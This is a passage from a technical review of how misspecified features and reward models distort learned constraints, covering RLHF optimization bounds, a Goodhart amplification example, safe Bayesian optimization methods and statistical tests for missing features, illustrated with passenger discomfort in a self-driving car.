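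Computation is a bigger obstacle. A class of a thousand models has about a million ordered pairs, and each pair needs a pass over the data. Nobody can list all the settings of a neural network. The usual gradient methods don't apply either, because rides enter or leave the comparison abruptly at the threshold. The 2024 paper states that the method does not appear computationally tractable. It reports no experiments and leaves open how common the amplification is in practice.

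The method also helps little when a feature is missing entirely. With speed as the only feature, ε was 1 over all combinations of speed and closeness, so the guaranteed limit on squared error, 17ε², is 17. This guarantee is useless because discomfort runs from 0 to 3, and any prediction in that range has a squared error of at most 9. Defining ε as an average error would not help, because a class with a small average error might contain only the patchy model.

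### Estimating discomfort over a whole ride

Software may also need to predict a long-run total, such as the discomfort remaining in a ride, with each later step discounted by γ. In off-policy evaluation, a learner estimates this total for one way of driving from data with a different mix of situations. The approximation factor is the learner's error divided by the error of the best linear function of the features. Ordinary least squares has a factor of 1 when data is unlimited and errors are averaged over that data.

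In *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) work out the lowest approximation factor that any method can guarantee with unlimited data.

| What the data contain | Factor for average error over the data | Factor for largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation, and the learner can tell them apart | 1 | 1 |
| Every situation, but the learner sees only the features | no fixed limit | about 2/(1 − γ) |
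| Only some situations | no fixed limit, can be infinite | no fixed limit, can be infinite |

A learner cannot distinguish situations that differ only in a feature it doesn't see. With γ = 0.9, its largest error can be about 20 times that of the best linear function. With γ = 0, the formula gives a factor of 2, which matches the limit of 2ε for single rides.

The factor can be infinite when the data leaves out some situations. Suppose every recording stops just before a junction. The discomfort still to come depends on what happens at the junction, so no method can estimate it from the recordings, even if some linear function gives the right value for every recorded situation.

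The way features change from one step to the next can cause the same failure. With a single feature φ, whose value at the next step is φ′, the standard method computes A, the average of φ(φ − γφ′), and divides by it to find the weight. If γ = 0.9 and the feature always rises from 0.9 to 1, then A = 0 and the method cannot compute the weight. Other methods cannot avoid this problem in general. For A = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, there are problems on which every method's largest error is at least 90 times that of the best linear function.

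When software learns how to act from recorded data, whether it can avoid amplification also depends on coverage. Amortila and colleagues (2024) replace least squares with disagreement-based regression in a standard algorithm, which reduces the loss due to misspecification from order ε√C/(1 − γ) to order ε/(1 − γ). With C = 100, that is a tenfold improvement, up to constants. The improvement requires data on every situation and action that the learned behaviour might reach. If the data cover every direction in the feature space but not all of those situations and actions, the constructions behind the √d factor apply, and amplification is unavoidable.

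### How optimization shifts the data

A new town or a night service changes the data from outside, but a system also shifts the data when it picks high-scoring options. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system shows the one with the highest learned score. Suppose people judged responses from the same language model to produce the training data. The system can show a particular response only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance in a single draw, so C is at most n.

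With n = 16, the mean squared error on the responses shown is at most 16 times the error in training. A rare response with the top score nearly reaches the limit on C. If it has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a single draw, it has a 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or 1.59%, chance of being the one shown, which is 15.9 times as high.

RLHF usually changes the language model itself. It maximizes the average reward minus λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model π₀, so a smaller λ means stronger optimization. As *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* derives, the solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(r(x)/λ) and rescales:

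π(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r/λ) over responses from π₀. This average cannot be smaller than exp(r_min/λ), where r_min is the lowest reward, and the numerator contains at most exp(r_max/λ). Dividing gives

C ≤ exp((r_max − r_min)/λ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 2.7 at λ = 1, about 150 at λ = 0.2 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Halving λ squares the bound, whereas doubling n only doubles the bound for best-of-n sampling. Replacing r_min with the average reward under π₀ gives a slightly better bound, because Z is also at least the exponential of that average divided by λ. Both bounds assume that the training responses came from π₀, and C can be larger if people judged responses from some other model.

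### Options whose errors flatter them

The density ratio limits how much the error can grow, but it ignores the tendency of optimization to favour overrated options.

A result that *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* calls Goodhart amplification describes this precisely. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper's learned reward, which mixes true acceptability q with a spurious feature s, is

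r = αq + (1 − α)s

where α is between 0 and 1. Training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty then multiplies the probability of outputs with acceptability q in proportion to

exp(αq/λ) × m(q)

where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/λ) over the original model's outputs with that acceptability.

If the spurious feature is unrelated to acceptability, m(q) is the same for all q, and training still improves acceptability, though less than the true reward would. Training may fail to improve acceptability when some unacceptable outputs have an especially high s. As λ shrinks, the outputs with the highest s dominate the average, so even a few of them can cause this failure.

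The paper's two-point example, mentioned earlier, in fact has three possible outputs, with α = 0.6.

| Output | Starting probability | True acceptability q | Spurious feature s | Learned reward r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Output 3 is the worst of the three but has the highest learned reward. The reward still looks reliable across the original model's outputs because its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88. The next table shows what happens under different amounts of optimization.

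| Optimization | Share of output 3 | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best of 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 16 | 28% | 0.76 |
| Best of 100 | 87% | 0.47 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.02 | 10% | 0.85 |
| Penalty with λ = 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |

Mild optimization helps because it mostly replaces output 2 with output 1. Stronger optimization replaces output 1 with output 3, and the average falls below its starting value with 19 or more samples, or when λ is below about 0.008. As λ approaches zero, the average approaches 0.4. The numbers are invented, so the example is not evidence of how often this happens.

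### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that many reward errors are harmless and some even help. They study policy gradient, the usual way to train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with above-average reward more likely in many small steps. In the simplest version, each output has its own feature and the model turns output scores into probabilities. The score of an output y then changes at the rate

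π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is its current probability and V is the current average reward. The factor π(y) protects against errors on rare outputs. In the example with three outputs and no penalty, the initial push towards output 1 is 19 times as strong as the push towards output 3, although output 3 has the higher reward.

From this formula, Shang and colleagues derive how different errors affect training.

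| Error in the learned reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad output scores above the best one | Harmful, since training can end at the bad output |
| A bad output that is common at the start gets a middling score | Harmful, since training can stall there |
| An output gets a wrong score that is below the starting average | Harmless, unless it is the best output |
| An output that is very rare at the start gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited training time |
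| A middling output that is common at the start scores too low | Can help, since training reaches the best output sooner |

A simulation with five outputs shows how a reward error can help training. The best output had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the other three −1. In one run, the model started with a 5% probability of producing the best output, 50% for the mediocre one and 45% for the rest. The average reward was therefore zero, so the initial push was 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 toward the best output and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 toward the mediocre one. Trained on the true rewards, the model concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled. When the mediocre output had a false reward of −1, the model went straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best output is rare enough at the start.

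These findings don't contradict the Goodhart example. The proof that errors on rare outputs are harmless applies only for a limited training time, and the highest starting probability it allows for those outputs shrinks exponentially as that time grows. With features of length 1, a training time of 1, a reward error of 1 and a tolerated change of one percentage point in output probabilities, the starting probability must be below about one in a million. In the Goodhart example, Output 3 starts at 2%, and the result describes training that has run to its end.

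Shang and colleagues also tested whether the distinction helps to choose reward models. They trained four language models, with one to three billion parameters, using 13 reward models each, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. Reward models are usually compared by ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs that they put in the right order. The researchers modified this measure so that it did not penalize mistakes in which the worse response scored below the language model's average. The modified measure usually predicted the improvement from training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it remained a poor guide. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help, which suggests that errors on rare responses were not the main reason accuracy predicted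 improvement poorly.

Another experiment trained the model Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions in the same response. One such instruction was to start with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier for the model before training, the half points could lead it to learn only that one. The all-or-nothing reward taught both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. When the instructions were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked. For some other pairs of instructions, half points succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so neither design is better in general.

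This is only limited reassurance for constraints. The helpful errors fall on common, mediocre outputs, but an engineer can't control where a missing feature causes errors. The most serious error for a constraint is to rate a forbidden option above the allowed ones, which is harmful in this analysis too. The protection for rare outputs also depends on the optimization method. A short policy-gradient run barely changes output 3's share, whereas best-of-100 sampling raises it from 2% to 87% without any training.

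## What the error does at the limit between allowed and forbidden

A small error in a learned constraint matters only for options close to the limit. But a system that maximizes reward under that constraint usually chooses one of those options.

### Why the chosen option lies near the limit

Rewards and constraints usually conflict. For example, a faster ride saves time but causes more discomfort. If speed can vary continuously, the best ride the model allows is therefore exactly at the learned limit, where the predicted discomfort is 1. Its true discomfort is 1 plus the amount by which the model underestimates it, so any underestimate, however small, means the ride is actually forbidden.

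The same thing happens with a finite list. Suppose 1,000 rides have true discomforts of 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 2, and more uncomfortable rides are always faster. The model overestimates or underestimates the discomfort of each ride by 0.05, at random. It misjudges only about 25 rides, and about half of those mistakes are harmless refusals. Yet the fastest ride it allows is almost certainly forbidden, because the chance that it overestimates all 25 rides just above the limit is one in 33 million. The chosen ride typically has a true discomfort of almost 1.05.

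If even the fastest available ride is comfortable, the limit doesn't affect the choice of ride, and errors near it do no harm. According to *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (2023), work on safe bandits with Gaussian processes typically assumes that the best option lies strictly inside the limit. That assumption is false for a car that could always go faster if passengers didn't mind.

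### Adaptive Constraint Learning on a misspecified constraint

The guarantee that Lindner and colleagues prove for Adaptive Constraint Learning assumes that the constraint is linear in the listed features. A small example shows what can happen when it isn't. Discomfort is again s + 2z with a limit of 1, and speed is both the only listed feature and the reward. Each answer has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the algorithm's intervals extend three standard errors to each side. The table assumes that the noise in each batch averages to zero.

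| Ride | Speed s | Closeness z | True discomfort | Interval after a batch of 10 | Interval after a batch of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 to 0.88 | already allowed |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.57 to 1.10 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.03 to 1.97 | already forbidden |

With a single feature, queries about the fastest ride give the most precise estimate of the weight, so the algorithm queries only ride 3. The answers average 1.5, which gives a weight of 1.5/0.9, or 1.67. After the first batch, the algorithm correctly allows ride 1 and forbids ride 3. The second batch halves the width of the intervals, and the algorithm marks ride 2 as allowed. Every ride is now classified, so it stops and returns ride 2, which is actually forbidden.

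More queries would only increase the algorithm's confidence in its mistake, because the intervals shrink around the projection. After 10,000 queries, the interval for ride 2 would run from about 0.825 to 0.842. The algorithm stops as soon as the intervals separate the projection's values from the limit, so it certifies a forbidden option especially quickly if the projection places that option well below the limit.

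The greedy variant of the algorithm would do better here, because it queries the undecided options themselves. It would start with ride 3, then query ride 2, get answers that average 1.3, and forbid ride 2 after about 70 of them. But it stops asking about an option once the interval lies on one side of the limit. If the answers about other rides place an option far enough below the limit, the greedy variant certifies that option without querying it.

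### Wider intervals and what they cost

An engineer who knows the approximation error ε can widen the algorithm's intervals to allow for it as well as for noise. By the √d bound of Lattimore and colleagues, least squares with well-planned queries predicts every option to within ε(1 + √(2d)) once the noise has averaged out. Adaptive Constraint Learning plans its later queries only for the undecided options, but the bound still holds for those, and the algorithm has already classified the rest. Adding ε(1 + √(2d)) to both sides of every interval therefore restores the guarantee that, with high probability, the algorithm never marks a forbidden option as allowed.

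This rule is derived from the two results and is not a published theorem. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation* (2021) studies the closest published setting, sorting options by whether their values exceed a threshold when the values are only approximately linear in the features. Li, Ma and colleagues widen intervals in a similar way to find all near-best options.

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) also widens the intervals for a known ε, but it does so for rewards. A wider reward interval makes the learner more willing to try an option because it might be better, whereas a wider constraint interval makes the learner refuse the option because it might be forbidden.

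With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the added width is about 0.15 on each side. The algorithm certifies an option only if the upper end of its interval is within the limit, and the estimate may already be 0.15 too high. Given enough queries, only options with a true margin of more than about 0.30 are therefore sure to pass. With a limit of 1, the algorithm may refuse any ride with a discomfort above 0.70. Rides with a margin below 0.15 pass only if the model underestimates their discomfort. With nine features, the 0.30 margin falls to about 0.10 and the 0.15 margin to about 0.05. Refusing options near the limit loses more reward than refusing the same number at random, because these options tend to have the highest reward.

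The algorithm also needs a new stopping rule, because some options will stay undecided forever. It can stop once the noise is smaller than the added width, ε√d, and reject the options that are still undecided. The noise after n queries is about √(d/n), which falls to ε√d when n reaches 1/ε². In the example, that is about 10,000 queries, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Further queries hardly help.

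If a feature is missing, ε is usually too large for this to work. For the three rides above, ε is 0.3 and the added width is 0.72, so the algorithm rejects all three, including ride 1, whose discomfort is only 0.6.

An interval can be wrong and still keep a system safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a system learning how its surroundings behave remains safe even if the truth lies outside its set of models, as long as the worst case within the set is at least as bad as the truth. An engineer therefore only has to guard against underestimating discomfort, but a missing feature causes such underestimates whenever a cyclist is closer than usual.

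### Limits and penalties under the same error

Lindner and colleagues' driving experiment compared limits with penalties only under the true weights. Simple bounds show how each design behaves when the learned constraint is wrong. Let e be the largest error of the fitted constraint, including any amplification.

- A system that keeps the learned value within the limit keeps the true value within the limit plus e. It also earns at least as much reward as the best option whose true value is e or more below the limit.
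- A system that maximizes reward minus λ times the learned value comes within 2λe of the best achievable score, where the score uses the true constraint value. But nothing bounds the constraint value itself, because a large enough reward can outweigh any discomfort.

The two designs also respond differently to different kinds of error.

| Error in the learned discomfort | Effect with a limit of 1 | Effect with a penalty weight λ |
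|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too low on every ride | Allows true discomfort up to 1.1 | None |
| Half the true value on every ride | Allows true discomfort up to 2 | Same as halving λ |
| 2 too low on one ride, right beside a cyclist | Allows that ride at any speed | Raises that ride's score by 2λ |

A hard limit is therefore likely to lead to a violation, but a small one if e is small. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit represents. Passengers would hardly notice the difference between a discomfort of 0.98 and 1.02, so slightly exceeding a comfort limit does little harm. If the limit marks the point at which the car touches a cyclist, even a tiny excess is a collision. A penalty tolerates uniform errors better but still needs retuning when the goal or the traffic changes. Neither a hard limit nor a penalty protects against the large error in the last row.

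### Safe optimization with a wrong smoothness assumption

Experiments on wrong function classes come mainly from safe Bayesian optimization, a method for tuning things like robot controllers and medical treatments. Every trial must be safe, since a bad setting could break the robot or hurt the patient. Safety usually means that a measured value, such as the patient's comfort, stays above a threshold.

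The standard algorithm, SafeOpt, begins with at least one setting known to be safe. A Gaussian process gives it an estimate and a standard deviation σ for every other setting, and it forms intervals of the estimate plus or minus βσ. It tries only settings it can certify as safe using these intervals, usually together with a bound on how steeply the function can change. Among those, it picks the most uncertain one that might either be the best or reveal more safe settings.

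The safety guarantee requires β to be at least B plus a noise term. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which is larger for functions that vary more strongly. If the norm is above B, the true function lies outside the assumed class, and the intervals may be too narrow.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that all the implementations they knew of skipped this calculation and set β by a rule of thumb, such as always using 2, 3 or 4. To test the consequences, they generated 100 random functions of one variable, each with a norm of 10, and ran several versions of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. In the table, performance is how far the final recommendation lies above the threshold, as a share of the best possible.

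| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

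The third row from the bottom shows the only version of SafeOpt with the right assumption, and almost a third of its runs never got started. Doubling B as a precaution kept more than two thirds from starting. With B too low, the rate of unsafe runs stayed, on average, below the 1% that the experimenters had chosen as acceptable. But the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function, and on the worst one the rate was 13 times as high. Someone who tested the algorithm on a few typical functions could easily have missed this.

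Users also have no good way to find the right B. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. According to *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025), most algorithms in the field still set β by hand.

A wrong kernel causes violations too. The kernel sets the Gaussian process's assumption about how quickly values change from one setting to the next. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) gave SafeOpt the correct norm for the true kernel but ran it with a different kernel. For a substantial part of the run, more than 30% of the trials up to that point had been unsafe, although the target was zero. In another test, with noisy measurements, SafeOpt with the wrong kernel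 met its target only when the noise was large, because noise widens the intervals.

These tests use synthetic functions whose inputs are all known, so they show the effect of an overly restrictive formula rather than of a missing input. Zhang and colleagues' test on film recommendations comes closest to learning what people object to from fixed features. They described each film by 20 features, learned from the ratings of 200 people, and assumed that a new user's rating is linear in them. A recommendation was unsafe if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt is supposed to make no unsafe recommendations, but it made some for the ten test users. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between its assumptions and the real ratings, though the test can't separate the effect of the linear model from that of B, which they simply set to 3.

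### Safety from a bound on the slope

LoSBO, the last version in the table, is the alternative that Fiedler and colleagues propose. Its safety rule ignores the Gaussian process and relies on two numbers, a bound L on how steeply the function can change and a bound E on the noise. In terms of discomfort, if a passenger rated one ride y, the algorithm may try another ride if

y + E + L × (distance between the two rides) ≤ 1

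The proof is that the true discomfort of the first ride is at most y + E, and moving to the second can add at most L times the distance between them. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose which safe ride to try next, so a bad model can waste trials, but it can no longer make the algorithm choose an unsafe ride.

The guarantee requires correct values of L and E. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests taking L from physical knowledge and detailed simulations. These sources are plausible for a motor but less so for a person's feelings about traffic. The results in the table also come from a favourable case, because the experimenters computed L from the true function and added 10%.

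If a feature is missing, no value of L is large enough. Rides A and B have the same speed, so the distance between them is zero, but their discomforts are 0.8 and 1.2. A larger E could cover the difference by treating closeness to cyclists as noise. But closeness can raise discomfort by as much as 2, so E would have to be at least 2. With a limit of 1, the rule would then permit nothing.

### Estimating the norm from data

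Another approach keeps SafeOpt's intervals but estimates B from the data. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements so far and choose a bound near the top of the range of their norms. As data accumulate, the random functions come to resemble the true one and the bound tightens.

The estimated bound was too low for two of 200 synthetic functions, well within the 10% that the guarantee allowed. On six simulated robotics tasks, the algorithm stayed safe and improved performance. SafeOpt often caused failures, such as a crashed lunar lander, when its guess for B was low, and mostly made little progress or stopped early when the guess was high. The algorithm also tuned a real pendulum's controller in 30 trials, none of them unsafe.

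The new guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the true function, so the choice of random functions amounts to a prior belief about it. The test on 200 functions was favourable because the experimenters built those functions in much the same way as the random ones. The random functions also depend only on the listed inputs, so they don't protect against a missing input.

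### A guaranteed rate of violations

Zhang and colleagues add online conformal prediction to SafeOpt. This method makes no assumption about the constraint function, but it allows some violations. The user chooses a rate α above zero, and the algorithm keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below α.

The algorithm adjusts β with a counter that goes up after every unsafe trial and down after every safe one. A higher counter means a larger β and therefore wider intervals. When the counter reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm returns to the settings known to be safe at the start. It stays there until the counter falls below 1.

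Suppose there are 100 trials, α is 0.1, the counter starts at 0, and the update rate, which controls the size of the counter's steps, is 10. An unsafe trial then raises the counter by 9.1, and a safe one lowers it by 0.9. After one unsafe trial, the algorithm must run about ten safe trials before it can explore again. At most 10 of the 100 trials can be unsafe, however wrong the Gaussian process is. A version for noisy feedback counts borderline results as unsafe and meets the target with a chosen probability, provided the user knows a bound on how often large noise occurs.

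The method kept to its target rates in all the experiments, including the one with films, and often lost little or no performance. With the wrong kernel and α = 0.3, it reached 97.5% of the best possible value after 20 trials, while SafeOpt reached 94.5% after 25. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) builds on the same update rule.

Of these alternatives, only this one can still work when a feature is missing, because its proof relies on actual outcomes rather than predictions. But the settings the algorithm falls back on must be safe whatever the missing features are. A slow ride does not qualify, because any ride is forbidden when a cyclist is right next to the car.

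Unlike the guarantee for Adaptive Constraint Learning, the conformal guarantee limits violations during the trials but does not cover the final recommendation. It also counts every violation equally, so a dull film counts as much as a collision. A guarantee on each separate trial again requires assumptions. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) takes this approach with newer uncertainty bounds.

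### When a wrong constraint does little harm

The result is more favourable for systems that sample from a fixed probability distribution and rule out anything that breaks a constraint. In *Exact Constrained Decoding for Sequence Models*, Patel and Damiano (2026) study hidden Markov models, which are used to infer a hidden sequence, such as a person's activities, from observations, such as wearable sensor readings. The user adds rules about the whole sequence, for instance that one activity must come before another.

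Let χ be the set of sequences that the user's rules allow and χ* the set that the true rules allow. Let μ be the probability that the model gives to a set before applying any rules. Patel and Damiano prove that the distributions under the two sets of rules differ by exactly

1 − μ(χ ∩ χ*) / max(μ(χ), μ(χ*))

The difference here is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the assumed rules allow sequences with a total probability of 80%, the true rules allow 78%, and sequences allowed by both total 76%. The distance is then 1 − 0.76/0.80, or 5 percentage points. A wrong rule does little harm if it misjudges only improbable sequences, regardless of the number of features.

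The identity is a fact about conditional probability, so it would also hold for rides drawn at random and then filtered by a learned constraint. In the example, the assumed rules wrongly allow sequences with a total probability of 4%, so 5% of what passes the filter is forbidden. But the identity describes random draws, and a system that searches for the highest reward among the allowed options may pick one of these forbidden sequences every time, as the example with 1,000 rides showed.

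The bound does not cover the single most probable sequence either, which is what users often want. Patel and Damiano tested this case with 150 synthetic sequences in which the true rules fixed the order of several activities. Leaving out the rules about order hardly mattered, because 99.3% of the inferred sequences still followed them. When they instead swapped two activities in the required order, every inferred sequence obeyed the wrong rule and none satisfied the true ones, but the share of correctly labelled time steps fell only from 98.1% to 92.8%. When the rules contradicted each other, the method returned no sequence, so a user would notice the mistake immediately. A user gets no such warning when sequences can satisfy the wrong rule, because every inferred sequence passes a check against the assumed rules.

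## Tests for whether the feature space is wrong

To find out whether a learned constraint's features leave something out, an engineer has to compare the model with something it could fail to match, such as people's choices, examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, or the predictions of a richer model. A check against the model's own assumptions will always pass. The tests differ in which kinds of misspecification they can detect.

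### Low confidence in every explanation

Most learners fix the inverse temperature β, which measures how reliably people choose. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β together with the weights θ and use the estimate, which they call situational confidence, as a warning sign. The estimated β is high when some set of weights explains what a person does, and low when none does, because the person then seems to act almost at random.

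The procedure is a Bayesian update over combinations of θ and β:

1. Give every combination the same probability. The robot experiments used 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.
2. After each demonstration, multiply the probability of each combination by the probability that this combination gives to the demonstration. Then rescale so that the total is 1.
3. For each weight vector, find the most probable β. If it lies below a chosen threshold for every weight vector, raise a flag.

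All the weight vectors must have the same length, because doubling the weights and halving β doesn't change any prediction. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with a few simulated demonstrations.

Suppose passengers choose between rides with β = 10, and the learner's only feature is speed. Because its weights have length 1, the learner can represent only two possibilities, that passengers like speed or that they dislike it. As in the earlier example, passengers compare a ride at speed 0.4 with one at speed 0.8.

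| Source of the comparisons | Passengers who prefer the slower ride | Best explanation | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 99.97% | they dislike speed | 20 |
| Second town | 0.25% | they like speed | 15 |
| Half from each town | 50.1% | they dislike speed | 0.01 |

The learner is confident within either town, even though its conclusion in the second town is wrong. The missing feature lowers β only when the relationship between closeness to cyclists and speed varies within the data. Asking passengers to compare rides A and B would not help estimate β, because the model predicts an even split whatever β is.

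The experiments with people had a similar mix of successes and failures. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to a table. The robot's three features were the efficiency of the motion, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop.

| What people tried to do | Feature listed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | yes | Right weights and high β for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
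| Keep the cup away from their own body | no | Lowest values of β, with no weights standing out |
| The same, from a different starting position | no | For some demonstrations, high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 |

In the third case, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so the listed laptop feature could explain them in place of the missing one. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all 12 combined, confidence stayed low, though the laptop explanation was slightly favored.

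The last case is closer to a false alarm. According to the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so their demonstrations looked careless even though the robot's feature space included the feature they had in mind.

When a person pushes the arm to correct it, the robot has to respond immediately, so Bobu and colleagues use a quicker estimate. It compares the person's push u with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

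β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the weight on effort. A push straight down moves the cup closer to the table efficiently, so the two pushes are nearly equal and the estimate is high. If the person is trying to turn the cup upright, the distance to the table changes only as a side effect. A much gentler push could have produced the same change in distance, so the estimate is low.

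The robot then learns less from a push when a listed feature is less likely to explain it. In a user study, 12 people corrected the robot on four tasks while it learned either this way or with a fixed β. The new method ended significantly closer to the desired behaviour when they corrected an unlisted feature (p = 0.001), but the methods did not differ significantly when they corrected a listed one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method. Their ratings of whether the robot completed the task or understood what they wanted did not differ significantly, which makes sense because ignoring a correction does not satisfy the person who made it.

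This is reasonable evidence that the signal is useful on a simple task with few features. However, the robot learned what a low estimate looks like from recorded pushes, and the experimenters knew whether the feature behind each push was listed. Engineers could make similar recordings by hiding known features from the robot, but they would have to assume that features nobody has thought of produce the same pattern.

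### A constraint that fits every example

A stricter test is to look for a contradiction. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) infers constraints from a demonstrator whose goal is known, such as taking the shortest path. If the demonstrator took a longer path than necessary, every shorter path that obeys the known rules must break an unknown one. A random search generates many of these shorter paths, and the learner treats them as unsafe.

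The learner describes the forbidden region as a set of boxes in the feature space. A solver then looks for box positions and sizes that meet two conditions:

- No point on a safe path lies inside a box.
- Every unsafe path has at least one point inside a box.

If the solver finds that no solution exists, the learner adds another box and tries again. It stops at the smallest number of boxes that fits all the examples.

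With speed as the only feature, a box is an interval of speeds. No single interval covers the forbidden rides C and E, at speeds 0.2 and 0.8, without also covering the allowed ride D, at 0.5, so the search fails with one box and succeeds with two. But no number of intervals can separate rides A and B, which share a speed of 0.6. The test can therefore distinguish a formula that is too simple from a missing input if the labels are exact.

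In practice the distinction is less clear, because a learner with enough boxes can fit almost any data. If ride B had a speed of 0.601, for example, a tiny box around that value would remove the contradiction. The number of boxes is therefore more informative than whether a solution exists. If that number levels off as examples accumulate, the boxes probably describe a real region, but if it keeps rising, the learner may just be memorizing individual rides.

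The smallest number of boxes that fits the demonstrations is also only a lower bound on the number that the true constraint needs. Chou and colleagues point out that data alone cannot provide an upper bound, because the demonstrations may never have come near some part of the forbidden region. If the engineer knows an upper bound from another source, the learner can use that many boxes and keep only the conclusions that hold for every solution, but this leaves more options undecided.

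The test also depends on the demonstrator being efficient. If someone takes a detour to see a lake, the shorter path looks forbidden. Chou and colleagues can allow for slightly inefficient demonstrators by treating a path as unsafe only if it is more efficient than the demonstrated one by a certain factor. If contradictions remain, the solver can look for the constraint that explains as many unsafe paths as possible. The result is then a matter of degree, and the engineer must decide how many unexplained paths suggest that the feature space is wrong.

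### A simple model against a richer one

Both of these tests can mistake human error for misspecification, a problem that comparing models on held-out data largely avoids. In *Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles*, Krishnamurthy and Athey (2021) consider a list of model classes ordered from simple to complex. They split the data in two, fit the simple class and the whole list on one part, and measure both squared errors on the other. Random mistakes in people's answers raise both errors equally, so they do not favour either model.

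The richer fit may still look better by luck, so the test allows for a margin. Suppose that both parts contain n answers between 0 and 1, and that the test should raise a false alarm with probability at most δ. For the simplest class on the list, the test declares misspecification if its error exceeds that of the richer fit by more than

4C × d ln(n) ln(6/δ) / n + (26/3) × ln(6/δ) / n

Here d is the complexity of the simple class (for a linear model, the number of weights), and C is a constant that depends on the fitting method.

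For example, suppose 90% of passengers object to rides at speeds 0.2 and 0.8, but only 10% object at 0.5, and the three speeds are equally common. The best straight line predicts 63% at every speed, which adds 0.142 to its mean squared error. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.31 for n = 1,000, so the test would probably miss the problem. The margin falls below 0.142 at about n = 2,400, or 4,800 answers in total.

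In general, Krishnamurthy and Athey prove that the number of answers needed grows in inverse proportion to the simple class's mean squared approximation error on the data. Their proof assumes that at least one class on the list is correct. If every class lacks the same feature, the richer model may be no better than the simple one. For rides A and B, even the most flexible function of speed can only predict their average, so the test detects no error.

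The test can therefore detect a missing feature only if the richer class includes that feature or something related to it. The engineer doesn't have to know which feature is missing. A model that also receives the time of day and the car's location might predict discomfort better than one that receives only speed, because cyclists are more common at some times and places. The improvement would show that speed is not enough, but not that cyclists are the reason.

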